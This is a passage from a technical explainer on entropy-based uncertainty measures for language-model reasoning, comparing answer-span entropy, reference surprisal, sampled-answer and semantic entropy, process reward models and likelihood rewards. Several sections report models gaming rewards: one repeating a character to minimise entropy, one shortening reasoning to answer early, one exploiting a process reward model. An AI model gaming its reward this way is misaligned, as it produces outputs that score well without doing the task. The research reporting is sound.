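|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 0.464 | 0.070 | 0.394 |
| Forcing an answer that starts with "a" | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.269 |
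| Forcing an answer that starts with "b" | 1.711 | 1.442 | 0.269 |

Forcing either answer gives the same drop in entropy, about two-thirds of the actual drop in H(Y|C). The step made the first choice more certain, which lowers the entropy measured along both paths. It also made the model less likely to reach the uncertain branch, which lowers H(Y|C) but not the entropy measured along any single path.

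The same gap matters in training. Huang and colleagues wanted to adapt Whisper, a speech recognition model, to each new recording by reducing its uncertainty about the transcript. Several earlier methods had the model write its most likely transcript, then adjusted the weights to lower the token entropies along it. Huang and colleagues show that this follows only part of the gradient of the true entropy and omits the part that accounts for probability moving from one transcript to another.

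A researcher can estimate H(Y|C) itself by sampling a few answers from the same context and averaging their summed token entropies. The sampling must use temperature 1 and no filter on unlikely tokens. Doing this for a few dozen contexts would also show how far the reference answers are from typical answers. This method takes more compute than a forward pass, but it needs fewer samples than sampled-answer entropy, which is based on counting how often each final answer appears.

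Even the entropy of the whole tree depends on what counts as a different answer. If the four endings after "b" are four ways of writing the same number, the model is uncertain between two values, and the entropy over values is 0.325 nats rather than 0.464. Herbold and Lemmerich therefore group paths with the same meaning before computing the entropy. This grouping doesn't work for token entropies, because a single next-token distribution doesn't show which continuations will mean the same thing.

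### From a total to a rate

The theorem is about the sum of the token entropies, but Guo's formula divides that sum by the number of tokens, which gives a rate in nats per token. If all possible answers have the same length, the division only changes the scale. In the example, the averages for the two kinds of answer are 0.163 and 0.856 nats per token. Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.232, which is half of 0.464.

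Averaging the per-answer rates no longer gives the true rate when answers differ in length. Suppose the answers starting with "b" have two more tokens, both certain. The entropy over whole answers is still 0.464 nats, and the average length is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 tokens, so the true rate is 0.211 nats per token. But averaging the two rates gives 0.9 × 0.163 + 0.1 × 0.428 = 0.189. This is too low because the long answers are the uncertain ones here, and dividing each sum by its own length reduces their influence. Dividing the total entropy of all the sampled answers by their total number of tokens avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues normalise their training objective this way.

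Dividing by length makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the result measures uncertainty per token rather than uncertainty about the whole answer. A 40-token answer with an average of 0.1 nats per token has a total of 4 nats, equivalent to about 55 equally likely options. A two-token answer with an average of 0.5 nats per token has a total of 1 nat, equivalent to fewer than three. The long answer has a lower average even though its total uncertainty is much higher.

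The choice between the mean and the sum of the token entropies doesn't matter when the reference answer stays the same and only the context changes, as when measuring the effect of reasoning. The answer's length is then constant, and multiplying the mean by it gives the sum. If a paper reports both the mean and the number of tokens, readers can use either measure.

### One context instead of an average over contexts

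In information theory, H(Y|C) usually means an average over contexts:

H(Y|C) = Σ P(c) H(Y | C = c), summing over every context c

A measurement on one question, with one chain of reasoning, estimates only the term H(Y | C = c). Papers often write both this term and its average over contexts as H(Y|C), so the two are easy to confuse. If a model is certain about half the questions in a dataset and has four equally likely answers to each of the others, the average is 0.69 nats, although each question's entropy is either 0 or 1.39 nats.

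Averaging over a dataset gets closer to H(Y|C), but the result depends on where the contexts came from. In Guo's study, the average describes how uncertain Qwen3-8B is after reading the kind of solution GPT-4o tends to write, and it might be different if Qwen3-8B had written the solutions itself. One reasoning chain per question is enough for a dataset average. Measuring how much reasoning helps on a particular question would require several chains for that question, since any one chain may be unusually clear or confused.

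### The model's distribution and the world's

All these entropies measure uncertainty in the model's predictions, which can be high even when the question determines the answer, as it does in most mathematics problems. For someone with unlimited time to calculate, H(Y|X), where X is the question, is zero for these problems before any reasoning starts. The model's entropy is above zero because it hasn't worked out the answer, or because it spreads probability over several ways of writing it. A fall in entropy during reasoning therefore shows that the reasoning has made the answer easier for the model to predict, even though the question already contained all the information.

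If the model's predictions matched the real distribution of answers, reference answers would behave like samples from the model. Each one would still give only a rough estimate of the entropy for its own question, but the errors would cancel over a large dataset. In the example, nine out of ten reference answers would start with "a" and one with "b", and their average would be 0.464 nats. The average becomes less reliable as the model's answers differ more from the reference answers.

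Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured a closely related mismatch. They gave the beginnings of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs to models from four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. At each position in the continuation, they compared the average token entropy when the model generated the continuation itself with the average surprisal of the actual next token when it read the human-written original. For a well-calibrated model, the two should be about equal.

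The surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising. The researchers suggest that a model occasionally picks a token it has seldom seen in training, which leaves it less certain how to continue, and that such errors accumulate. Larger models were hardly better than small ones on articles and stories, though size helped more on programs. These were base models, trained only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy but raised the surprisal on human text, and in the largest models the entropy ended up too low.

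This comparison shows that a model's uncertainty on its own text can be a poor guide to how well it predicts someone else's. It does not directly show how token entropy differs between model text and human text, because the number for human text was surprisal. Errors have little room to build up within a reference answer of a few tokens. But the reasoning before the answer may be thousands of tokens long, so a human solution and a model's own solution could lead to different entropies partly because one is more familiar to the model.

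Ahmed and Singh restate a bound on the gap between a model's entropy on its own text and its average surprisal on real text. For a three-token answer, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a prediction error of 0.01 nats per token, the bound is about 11 nats, far more than the entropy most three-token answers would have. Real gaps are probably much smaller, but accurate next-token predictions don't guarantee this.

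### Information gain

Guo defines the usefulness of a chain of reasoning Z as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, Z)

This is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the reasoning, often called information gain. The gain from a step is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. If the entropy is 1.2 nats before any reasoning and then 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4 after three steps, the gains are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. They add up to the total drop of 0.8 because each intermediate entropy is added once and subtracted once. When the entropies are means over the answer span, the gains are in nats per token.

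The second step in this example has a negative gain. A measured gain can be negative for several reasons, though this seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, which says that conditioning on more information cannot raise entropy, so mutual information is never negative.

The theorem is about averages. Suppose a model initially gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. In 80% of cases, its reasoning confirms the first answer and the entropy falls to zero. In the other 20%, the reasoning reveals a problem that leaves the two answers equally likely, and the entropy rises to 0.693 nats. The average entropy after reasoning is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats, so the average gain is 0.186 nats. But in one case out of five, the gain is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368 nats. This doesn't mean the reasoning has failed, because casting doubt on a likely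 answer can be very useful, especially if the answer is wrong.

The theorem also requires both entropies to come from a single joint distribution. The model's prediction before reasoning would have to equal the average of its predictions after reasoning, weighted by how likely it was to write each chain. Nothing in a language model enforces this. Without reasoning, a model might put a probability of 0.95 on a familiar number, but after reasoning, split its probability between two other numbers. If it did this on most questions, even the average gain over the dataset would be negative.

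Unfamiliar input makes such inconsistencies more likely. Luo and colleagues measured how much an image reduces a model's uncertainty about each token of its reasoning. To get the entropy without the image, they deleted the image from the input and ran the model again. The model had learned to reason with an image present, and they note that deleting it put the model outside its training distribution, which could distort its predictions. A similar problem could affect measurements on reasoning models, which normally think before answering. Forcing the answer immediately after the question puts such a model in a situation it may rarely have seen in training, and the whole calculation starts from the resulting entropy.

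In the paper's experiments, fewer than about 1% of reasoning tokens had a negative gain, and most of those were within 0.05 nats of zero. The paper attributes the negative values to unfamiliar input, rounding and the trained model only approximating the true distribution. Its main text also describes the gain as almost surely non-negative for each token, but the theorem does not support this, because even with a perfect model, a particular image could make a particular token harder to predict. The low rate also comes only from removing images from the input of one family of models, so it is not a good guide to how often a reasoning step will have a negative gain.

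Using a fixed reference answer can also produce negative values. The theorem applies to the entropy of the whole tree, and a single path can become more uncertain while the tree becomes less so. For example, suppose a step raises the probability of "a" from 0.9 to 0.99, but also increases the number of equally likely endings after "b" from four to 20. The true entropy falls from 0.464 to 0.086 nats, but the entropy measured along a forced answer that starts with "b" rises from 1.711 to 3.052 nats.

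Negative gains should stay in the data, because replacing them with zero would raise the average gain in the earlier example from 0.186 to 0.260 nats and make the reasoning look 40% more informative than it was. A gain of −0.001 nats may well be rounding error, but one of −0.3 is worth investigating by reading the step and checking which answer token became less certain.

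## What the measure needs in place of a reward model or labels

Guo presents answer-span entropy as a way to judge reasoning without an additional reward model or external supervision. It does work without an additional reward model, but it avoids external supervision only for one-token answers. A longer answer has to be supplied, and Guo takes it from the dataset.

### Process reward models and their labels

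Researchers often judge individual reasoning steps with a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to predict whether each step is correct. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole solution. It usually learns only from whether the final answer was right, so it can learn to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a process reward model (PRM) on human judgements. People read solutions written by a model and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. Training used the labels only up to the first wrong step. The PRM processes a solution in one forward pass and outputs the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these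 probabilities, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6 would score about 0.51.

The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat the human labelling to compare training methods, so they used their large PRM to label the data for smaller PRMs. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as accurate but costly and limited in scale.

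Automatic labelling takes less human time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and the step's label is the share of them that reach the reference answer. If six out of eight do, the label is 0.75. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) warns that these labels are noisy and depend heavily on how the continuations are sampled. For example, a wrong step can get a high label if the model corrects the mistake in its continuations.

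Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also removed the need for reference answers. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability an ordinary language model gave to that sign. They used these probabilities to train a PRM to predict the position of the first error. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels. When each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.1% without labels and 60.0% with them. A lack of labels therefore no longer rules out a PRM, although someone still has to train it.

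### What answer-span entropy avoids and what it doesn't

Answer-span entropy requires no training and no step labels. Guo used Qwen3-8B unmodified. A solution with ten steps requires only 11 measurements, one before the reasoning and one after each step. If a different model wrote the reasoning, scoring requires a second model, but that model needs no special preparation.

The reference answer, however, is a label, since someone had to solve the problem to supply it. Guo lists this as a limitation because correct answers are unavailable in real use. The study also uses the answers to sort solutions into correct and incorrect ones, but any test of a measure needs labels for that. Only the use of the answers to compute the measure counts against the claim that it needs no labels.

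A PRM may need a large labelled dataset for training, but it can then score solutions to new problems whose answers nobody knows. Answer-span entropy can be used immediately, but only on problems with known answers.

| Method | Training | Labels used in training | Reference answer for each new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with human labels | Yes | Steps, up to the first error | No |
| PRM with Math-Shepherd labels | Yes | Final answers | No |
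| Unsupervised PRM | Yes | None | No |
| Entropy of a longer answer | No | None | Yes |
| Entropy of a one-token answer | No | None | No |

### Where the reference enters the formula

Token entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct, so the reference answer affects the measure only by providing the prefix for later positions and setting the number of positions.

In the earlier example with the three-token answer 1/11, the first entropy depends only on the context, the second also on "1", and the third on the context, "1" and "/". None of them depends on the last token, "11", so if "12" is also a single token, changing the reference to the wrong answer 1/12 would leave the mean at 0.488 nats. Changing it to 2/22 would leave the first entropy the same but could change the other two, because the model would compute them after reading "2" instead of "1".

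Replacing the last token of the reference answer with any other token is a useful test of the code. The result should not change, apart from rounding. If it does, the code is probably reading the rows one position too late. The test doesn't work if the span includes the end-of-text token, because the prediction for that token depends on the last token of the answer.

### One-token answers

If the answer is a single token and the span excludes the end-of-text token, there is no prefix, so the measurement needs no reference and Guo's claim is true without qualification.

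In *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025) used this to find which questions are difficult for a small model. They gave the model multiple-choice questions, prompted it to reply with only the number of the correct option, and computed the entropy of that one token over the full vocabulary. Low entropy was a moderately good sign of a correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.72 for two small models and 0.80 for the larger Phi-4. A large model's estimates of how much reasoning each question needed were less predictive, with an average AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

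They then trained the small models on worked reasoning for the high-entropy questions and on answers alone for the rest. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 52% accuracy, compared with 50% when every question came with reasoning and 39% when none did. The mixed approach used 79% fewer tokens than giving reasoning for every question. They needed correct answers to train the models and to calculate AUROC, but not to calculate entropy.

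In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's one-token entropy with the average for two larger models. In each round of training, they favoured questions where the small model was much less certain than the larger ones. Average accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 55.1% when they picked questions at random with the rest of the method unchanged. Here too, the training data included correct answers, but the entropy calculation didn't use them.

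The answer must be a single token. These studies used questions with up to ten numbered options, and some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0". The entropy of the first token then treats options 1 and 10 as the same choice. Labelling the options with letters avoids this.

### Using the model's own answer

When the answer has several tokens and no reference exists, researchers can use a pseudo-label, which is an answer the model wrote that they treat as correct. The simplest way to get one is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each position. The model computes every next-token distribution while it writes, so calculating the entropies doesn't require a second pass. The resulting measure is close to the one Fomicheva and colleagues used for translations in 2020.

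A pseudo-label that matches the reference token for token gives the same entropy, but a wrong one can remove the high entropy that would have signaled a mistake. In the earlier example of a model that was confident in a wrong answer, forcing the correct answer gave a high entropy of 1.442 nats. Forcing the model's own answer gives only 0.056 nats, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer.

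This could affect many problems in a dataset like Guo's. Qwen2.5-32B solved 95% of the algebra problems but only 63% of the intermediate algebra problems, so if its final answers served as pseudo-labels, about 5% of them would be wrong in the first subject and 37% in the second. The wrong solutions are the ones a researcher most wants to detect. Guo measured correct and incorrect solutions against the right answer, so any difference between the two groups might shrink or vanish with pseudo-labels.

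The model's answer can also change during the reasoning. It might be "12" after the second step and "1/11" after the fifth. The entropy would then be averaged over one token at first and three later, so a drop between the two would be hard to interpret. Using the final answer at every step solves this, but that answer isn't available until the reasoning is finished, which is too late to decide whether to stop early.

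Huang and colleagues' speech recognition experiments give some idea of what a single pseudo-label can leave out. The table compares training on the most likely transcript with the complete method, which used 16 sampled transcripts. It shows the percentage of word errors, including missing and added words.

| | No adaptation | Most likely transcript | 16 sampled transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise, average | 22.53 | 21.91 | 20.77 |
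| Foreign accents, average | 19.35 | 18.77 | 17.05 |
| Spanish accents only | 18.31 | 19.47 | 17.57 |

The pseudo-label helped on average but made results worse for Spanish accents, possibly because training made the model more certain of transcripts that were already wrong. The complete method needed several samples to work well, and with only one it did worse than lowering token entropy alone. These experiments used entropy to update the model's weights, so they show the risk of training on a pseudo-label more directly than the error in measuring with one.

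### Entropy as a training reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high numerical rewards become more likely. Low entropy is an attractive reward because it takes very little computation and needs no labels. But the model can then lower its entropy by changing what it writes, and the easiest changes may not improve its answers. Most experiments with this reward use the entropy of the model's own text rather than of a reference answer.

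Low entropy can work as the only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from rewarding models for low average token entropy over the whole response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 11% to 27% on 30 harder competition problems. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answers correctly raised its score on the harder problems to 15.6%, so better formatting does not explain the whole gain. However, the model had trained on the problems it was tested on, though without their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with separate training and test questions, it improved by only half a point.

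Training a model to minimise entropy can also fail completely. In an experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a smaller model trained this way soon repeated the same character in response to every prompt, because repetition is highly predictable and so gets a high reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards based on a model's own confidence helped base models early in training but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. That finding is hard to reconcile with the gains that Prabhudesai and colleagues reported, since all their models had already been trained to follow instructions.

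*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the successes and the failures. The researchers tested several rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement between its answers, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. They show that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. If its most likely answer is usually right, training makes it right more often, but if that answer is wrong, training makes the model more certain of the mistake. Performance did not collapse with small training sets, which may partly explain why training on 30 problems went well.

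In *ETR*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a correctness check. Their method, Entropy Trend Reward, measures the next-token entropy after each step of reasoning and rewards a downward trend, giving early drops more weight than late ones. In the full method, a wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a correct answer gets 1 plus the weighted entropy reward. The researchers also trained a version with the entropy reward alone. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

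| Reward | AMC23 | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0 | 43.3 | 85.0 | 24.2 |
| Entropy trend and correctness | 87.5 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 37.4 |
| Entropy trend only | 65.0 | 23.3 | 78.6 | 29.8 |

Without the correctness check, accuracy fell on all three sets of mathematics problems. The model solved 32 fewer problems on MATH500, but only six fewer on each of AMC23 and AIME24. Its average response on MATH500 shrank from about 4,200 tokens to 700, which suggests that it learned to answer too soon. Accuracy on the science questions rose, so the entropy reward is not always harmful by itself, but it did worse than the combined reward on every test.

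In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also give an entropy bonus only when the final answer is correct, because a model could otherwise earn it with reasoning that looks plausible but is wrong. The bonus depends on an entropy score, which adds up the drops in token entropy during the reasoning, adjusted for length. A correct answer earns 1 point plus 0.3 times the entropy score, up to 1.5, while a wrong answer earns 0.1 however much its entropy falls. The bonus therefore only helps to choose between correct solutions, which would otherwise all earn the same reward. Jiang and colleagues add that it does not replace checking the steps, since entropy can also drop after a wrong step.

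A model could exploit the bonus even when its solutions are correct. The bonus counts drops in entropy but doesn't subtract rises, so the model could earn more by repeatedly becoming uncertain and then certain again. Jiang and colleagues checked for this on GSM8K and found that the total rise in entropy stayed about equal to the total drop. That would happen even with exploitation, because a long series of rises and drops that ends near its starting point must nearly cancel out. They also found that entropy changed direction about 610 times per solution, down from 1,013 with a reward for correctness alone. But the solutions were also about 40% shorter, so the number of changes per token was almost the same. This is some evidence against exploitation, but weaker than the raw counts suggest.

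Process reward models (PRMs) have similar problems when used as rewards. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM trained on human labels as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training with their unsupervised PRM lasted longer and finished for two models, but a third model learned to exploit the PRM.

Answer-span entropy would also need a separate correctness check, even though its input includes the correct answer. With a one-token answer, reasoning that makes the model certain of the wrong option would earn the same reward as reasoning that makes it certain of the right one. The reward would have to depend on whether the model's final answer matches the reference, or use the probability of the reference answer instead of entropy.

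## Choosing between entropy, the reference answer's probability and sampled answers

Answer-span entropy can't show whether a model favours the right answer, because its formula doesn't distinguish the correct token from the others. Two other scores are easy to confuse with it. Reference surprisal measures how unlikely the reference answer is under the model's predictions. Sampled-answer entropy measures how much the final answers vary when the model finishes the same problem many times.

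| Score | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-span entropy | (1/m) Σ Hₜ | A reference answer and one forward pass, with the full distribution at each position |
| Reference surprisal | −Σ ln p(yₜ) | A reference answer and one forward pass, with one probability at each position |
| Sampled-answer entropy | −Σ (nⱼ/k) ln (nⱼ/k) | k generated continuations and a rule for deciding which answers are the same |

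Here p(yₜ) is the probability of the reference token at position t, given the context and the earlier reference tokens. nⱼ is how many of the k samples ended in answer j. Dividing reference surprisal by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy, and raising e to the cross-entropy gives the perplexity.

### A confident prediction of the wrong token

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.97, a second 0.02 and a third 0.01. The entropy is the same whichever token is correct, but the surprisal is not:

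| Reference token | Probability | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.97 | 0.154 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.154 | 3.91 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.154 | 4.61 |

Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, and surprisal measures how unlikely the model considers the reference token. Entropy can also be high when surprisal is low. If the reference token has a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 other tokens share the rest equally, the surprisal is only 0.69 nats but the entropy is 4.15 nats.

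For the answer 1/11 in the earlier example, the three reference tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.98 and 0.90. The reference surprisal is 0.819 nats, or 0.273 per token, compared with an answer-span entropy of 0.488. If the reference were 1/22, the mean surprisal would rise to 1.005 nats, but the entropy would stay at 0.488.

### How the two scores meet on average

Entropy is the expected surprisal if the model's probabilities are right. In the example, the first token would be correct 97% of the time, the second 2% and the third 1%, so the average surprisal would be 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 3.91 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.154 nats. The surprisal on a single question can still be 4.61 nats, when the third token is correct.

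If the model's probabilities are wrong, the averages usually differ. Suppose that whenever the model makes this prediction, the three tokens turn out to be correct 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The average surprisal is then 0.84 nats, more than five times the entropy. An identity that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use to analyse training divides this average into two parts:

average surprisal = entropy of the real frequencies + KL divergence from the real frequencies to the model's

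Here the two parts of the average surprisal are 0.61 and 0.23 nats. The model's own entropy of 0.154 appears in neither, so a researcher cannot calculate the average surprisal from entropy alone.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) uses this relationship as a check by comparing surprisal on real text with entropy on the model's own text, as Cao and colleagues do. A large gap is evidence of a poor match, but the gap can also be small when the match is poor, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others. The two scores can also behave differently during reasoning, where Guo found that only entropy consistently separated correct chains from incorrect ones.

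### The reference's probability as a reward

A training reward has to favour the right answer, so methods that use a reference answer usually reward its probability rather than low entropy. After the model writes its reasoning and answer, the training software replaces the answer with the reference and computes the reference's probability under teacher forcing, which requires no answer-checking program.

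There are several ways to combine the token probabilities. *RLPR* (2025) averages them, because in its experiments the normalised product (the geometric mean) was noisy and too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. Suppose a four-token answer has three tokens at 0.9 and one unusual word at 0.01. The average is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.29. If the unusual word had a probability of 0.0001, the average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.09.

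*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices on two models with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows results for the Llama model on a set of mathematics problems. "Top answer" means the model picked the most likely token at each step of the answer, and "sampled answer" means it sampled the answer at temperature 1.

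| Reward | Top answer correct (%) | Sampled answer correct (%) | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |

All four rewards led to similar accuracy when the model gave its top answer. The log probability reward gave the lowest perplexity but the worst sampled answers, probably because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the reference's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward drops by less than 0.01, while the log probability reward drops by 4.6. The model therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

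Plain probability fails as a reward for long answers. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Raising every token to 0.95 is a large improvement, but it raises the total to only 0.00004, so the reward hardly changes. The log probability, by contrast, rises from −21 to −10. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the Llama model on mathematical proofs, the probability reward left perplexity at 3.62, and the log probability reward lowered it to 3.04. However, the log probability reward taught the model to predict the proofs without reasoning about them. It shortened the reasoning from 474 tokens to nine, and ordinary training on the proofs without any reasoning gave the same perplexity.

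*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar reward to ordinary text, which has no reference answer. The model reads the beginning of a document, writes a short thought and predicts the next token. The reward is the log probability of the actual next token after the thought, minus its log probability under a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92 nats. The average of this reward over the real distribution of next tokens equals the reduction in cross-entropy.

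Training with the new reward raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training on the same text. The two methods scored within a point of each other in mathematics. Most of the advantage came from the science and general knowledge tests, where ordinary training lowered the average from 34.5% to 32.0% and the new reward raised it to 39.7%.

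*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards individual steps. It first shows the model the correct answer, has it write several chains of reasoning, and keeps the chain that gives the reference answer the highest log probability. For each step of a new attempt, it measures how much the attempt so far raises the log probability of a later part of the chosen chain, compared with a masked version of the attempt. It takes the largest gain over all possible starting points in the chain. The reward for the last step is the log probability of the reference answer. *P2S* uses these rewards only when every attempt at a question has failed.

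A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.7% on a reading comprehension test and 24.3% on medical questions, compared with 67.6% and 22.9% when trained with the *RLPR* reward. Without the step rewards, the reading score was 68.4%. When Zhong and colleagues picked the reference chain at random, it fell to 66.2%, which was worse than leaving out the step rewards.

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, compared a correctness reward with the log probability of the reference answer on the same training data. Scores on mathematics and science were nearly equal (31.48% with the correctness reward and 31.49% with log probability), but log probability did better on general knowledge and reasoning (36.4% against 34.6%). Their full method also gives more credit to reasoning tokens that become more likely when the prompt includes the correct answer. It scored 34.0% on mathematics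 and science and 37.0% on general knowledge and reasoning. More than half of the extra gain in mathematics and science came from one competition test, AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of four problems out of 40. Piao and Park warn that the token credit may reward words that merely give away the answer.

A related method, from *What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), uses surprisal to weight the tokens of a worked solution in training. It computes each token's surprisal with and without the question, keeping the earlier solution tokens fixed. If the question lowers a token's surprisal from 2 nats to 0.5, a 75% reduction, that token gets more weight than one whose surprisal is the same without the question.

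### Counting sampled answers

Sampled-answer entropy doesn't require logits or a reference answer, so it also works with closed models. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples five continuations of up to 150 tokens from a partly finished chain of reasoning at temperature 0.7, then extracts the final number from each. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, uses the same settings. It also strips currency symbols, thousands separators and a final ".0" from answers to school mathematics problems, so "$1,200.0" and "1200" count as the same answer.

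With five samples, the entropy can take only seven values. It is zero if all five agree, 0.50 nats if four agree, and 1.61 nats if all five differ. A small change in the model's uncertainty therefore doesn't affect the measured entropy unless it changes how many samples give each answer.

Small samples also give entropy estimates that are too low on average, because they tend to miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.325 nats. With five samples, all five agree 59% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and the average estimate is 0.219. With 16 samples, the average is about 0.29. Sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of 1 usually lowers the estimate further. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the estimate by ln k, where k is the number of samples. This puts results from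 different sample sizes on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't remove the bias.

Sampling five answers at each of 11 points in a ten-step solution takes 55 continuations and up to 8,250 generated tokens, compared with 11 forward passes under teacher forcing. Agreement among the samples is also not evidence of correctness by itself, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a sampled-answer entropy of zero.

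### Different wordings of the same answer

The main advantage of sampled answers is that software can group those with the same meaning. For example, two models might give only three-token answers to a question whose reference answer is "1/2". Model A always answers one half, but is equally likely to write it as "1/2" or "0.5". Model B always writes fractions, but is equally likely to answer "1/2" or "1/3".

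| Score (nats) | Model A: "1/2" or "0.5" | Model B: "1/2" or "1/3" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-span entropy | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Reference surprisal | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Entropy over values, with many samples | 0 | 0.693 |

Model A is uncertain at the first token, where it chooses between "1" and "0", and Model B is uncertain at the last token. Each choice contributes ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so answer-span entropy can't distinguish uncertainty about notation from uncertainty about the answer. Reference surprisal has the same problem here, because it counts only one wording as correct.

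Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define a version of surprisal that fixes this by adding the probabilities of all the valid answers before taking the logarithm. If "1/2" and "0.5" both count as valid, the result is 0 for Model A and still 0.693 for Model B. This method takes one extra forward pass for each accepted wording, and it works only if the list of wordings is nearly complete.

Numbers are easy to compare, but answers in ordinary sentences are harder. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. Their method has three steps:

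1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group answers that imply each other. A smaller language model checks both directions, taking the question into account.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups. A common alternative uses the share of samples in each group.

In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three wordings is 0.943 nats. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.325 nats. The paper's table gives 0.31 and 0.16 because it divides these entropies by the number of wordings or meanings.

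Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the groupings by hand and found them 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Semantic entropy, like other estimates based on counting a few samples, tends to be too low. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes a correction that estimates the number of distinct meanings.

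The result can only be as accurate as the grouping. If ten samples all mean the same thing but the software splits them into groups of seven and three, the entropy is 0.61 nats instead of zero. If it puts five answers of "Paris" and five of "Madrid" in one group, the entropy is zero instead of 0.69 nats. *Position* (2026), which argues that most uncertainty methods for language models are really forms of clustering, emphasises the error of splitting answers that mean the same thing.

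Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found both kinds of error when they tested standard comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Sentence encoders, which turn text into vectors and compare their directions, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that were identical except for a contradictory key fact. These tools respond mostly to topic and wording, so they can miss such a contradiction. Models that test whether one answer implies another, like the one used for semantic entropy, made the opposite error. They gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital.

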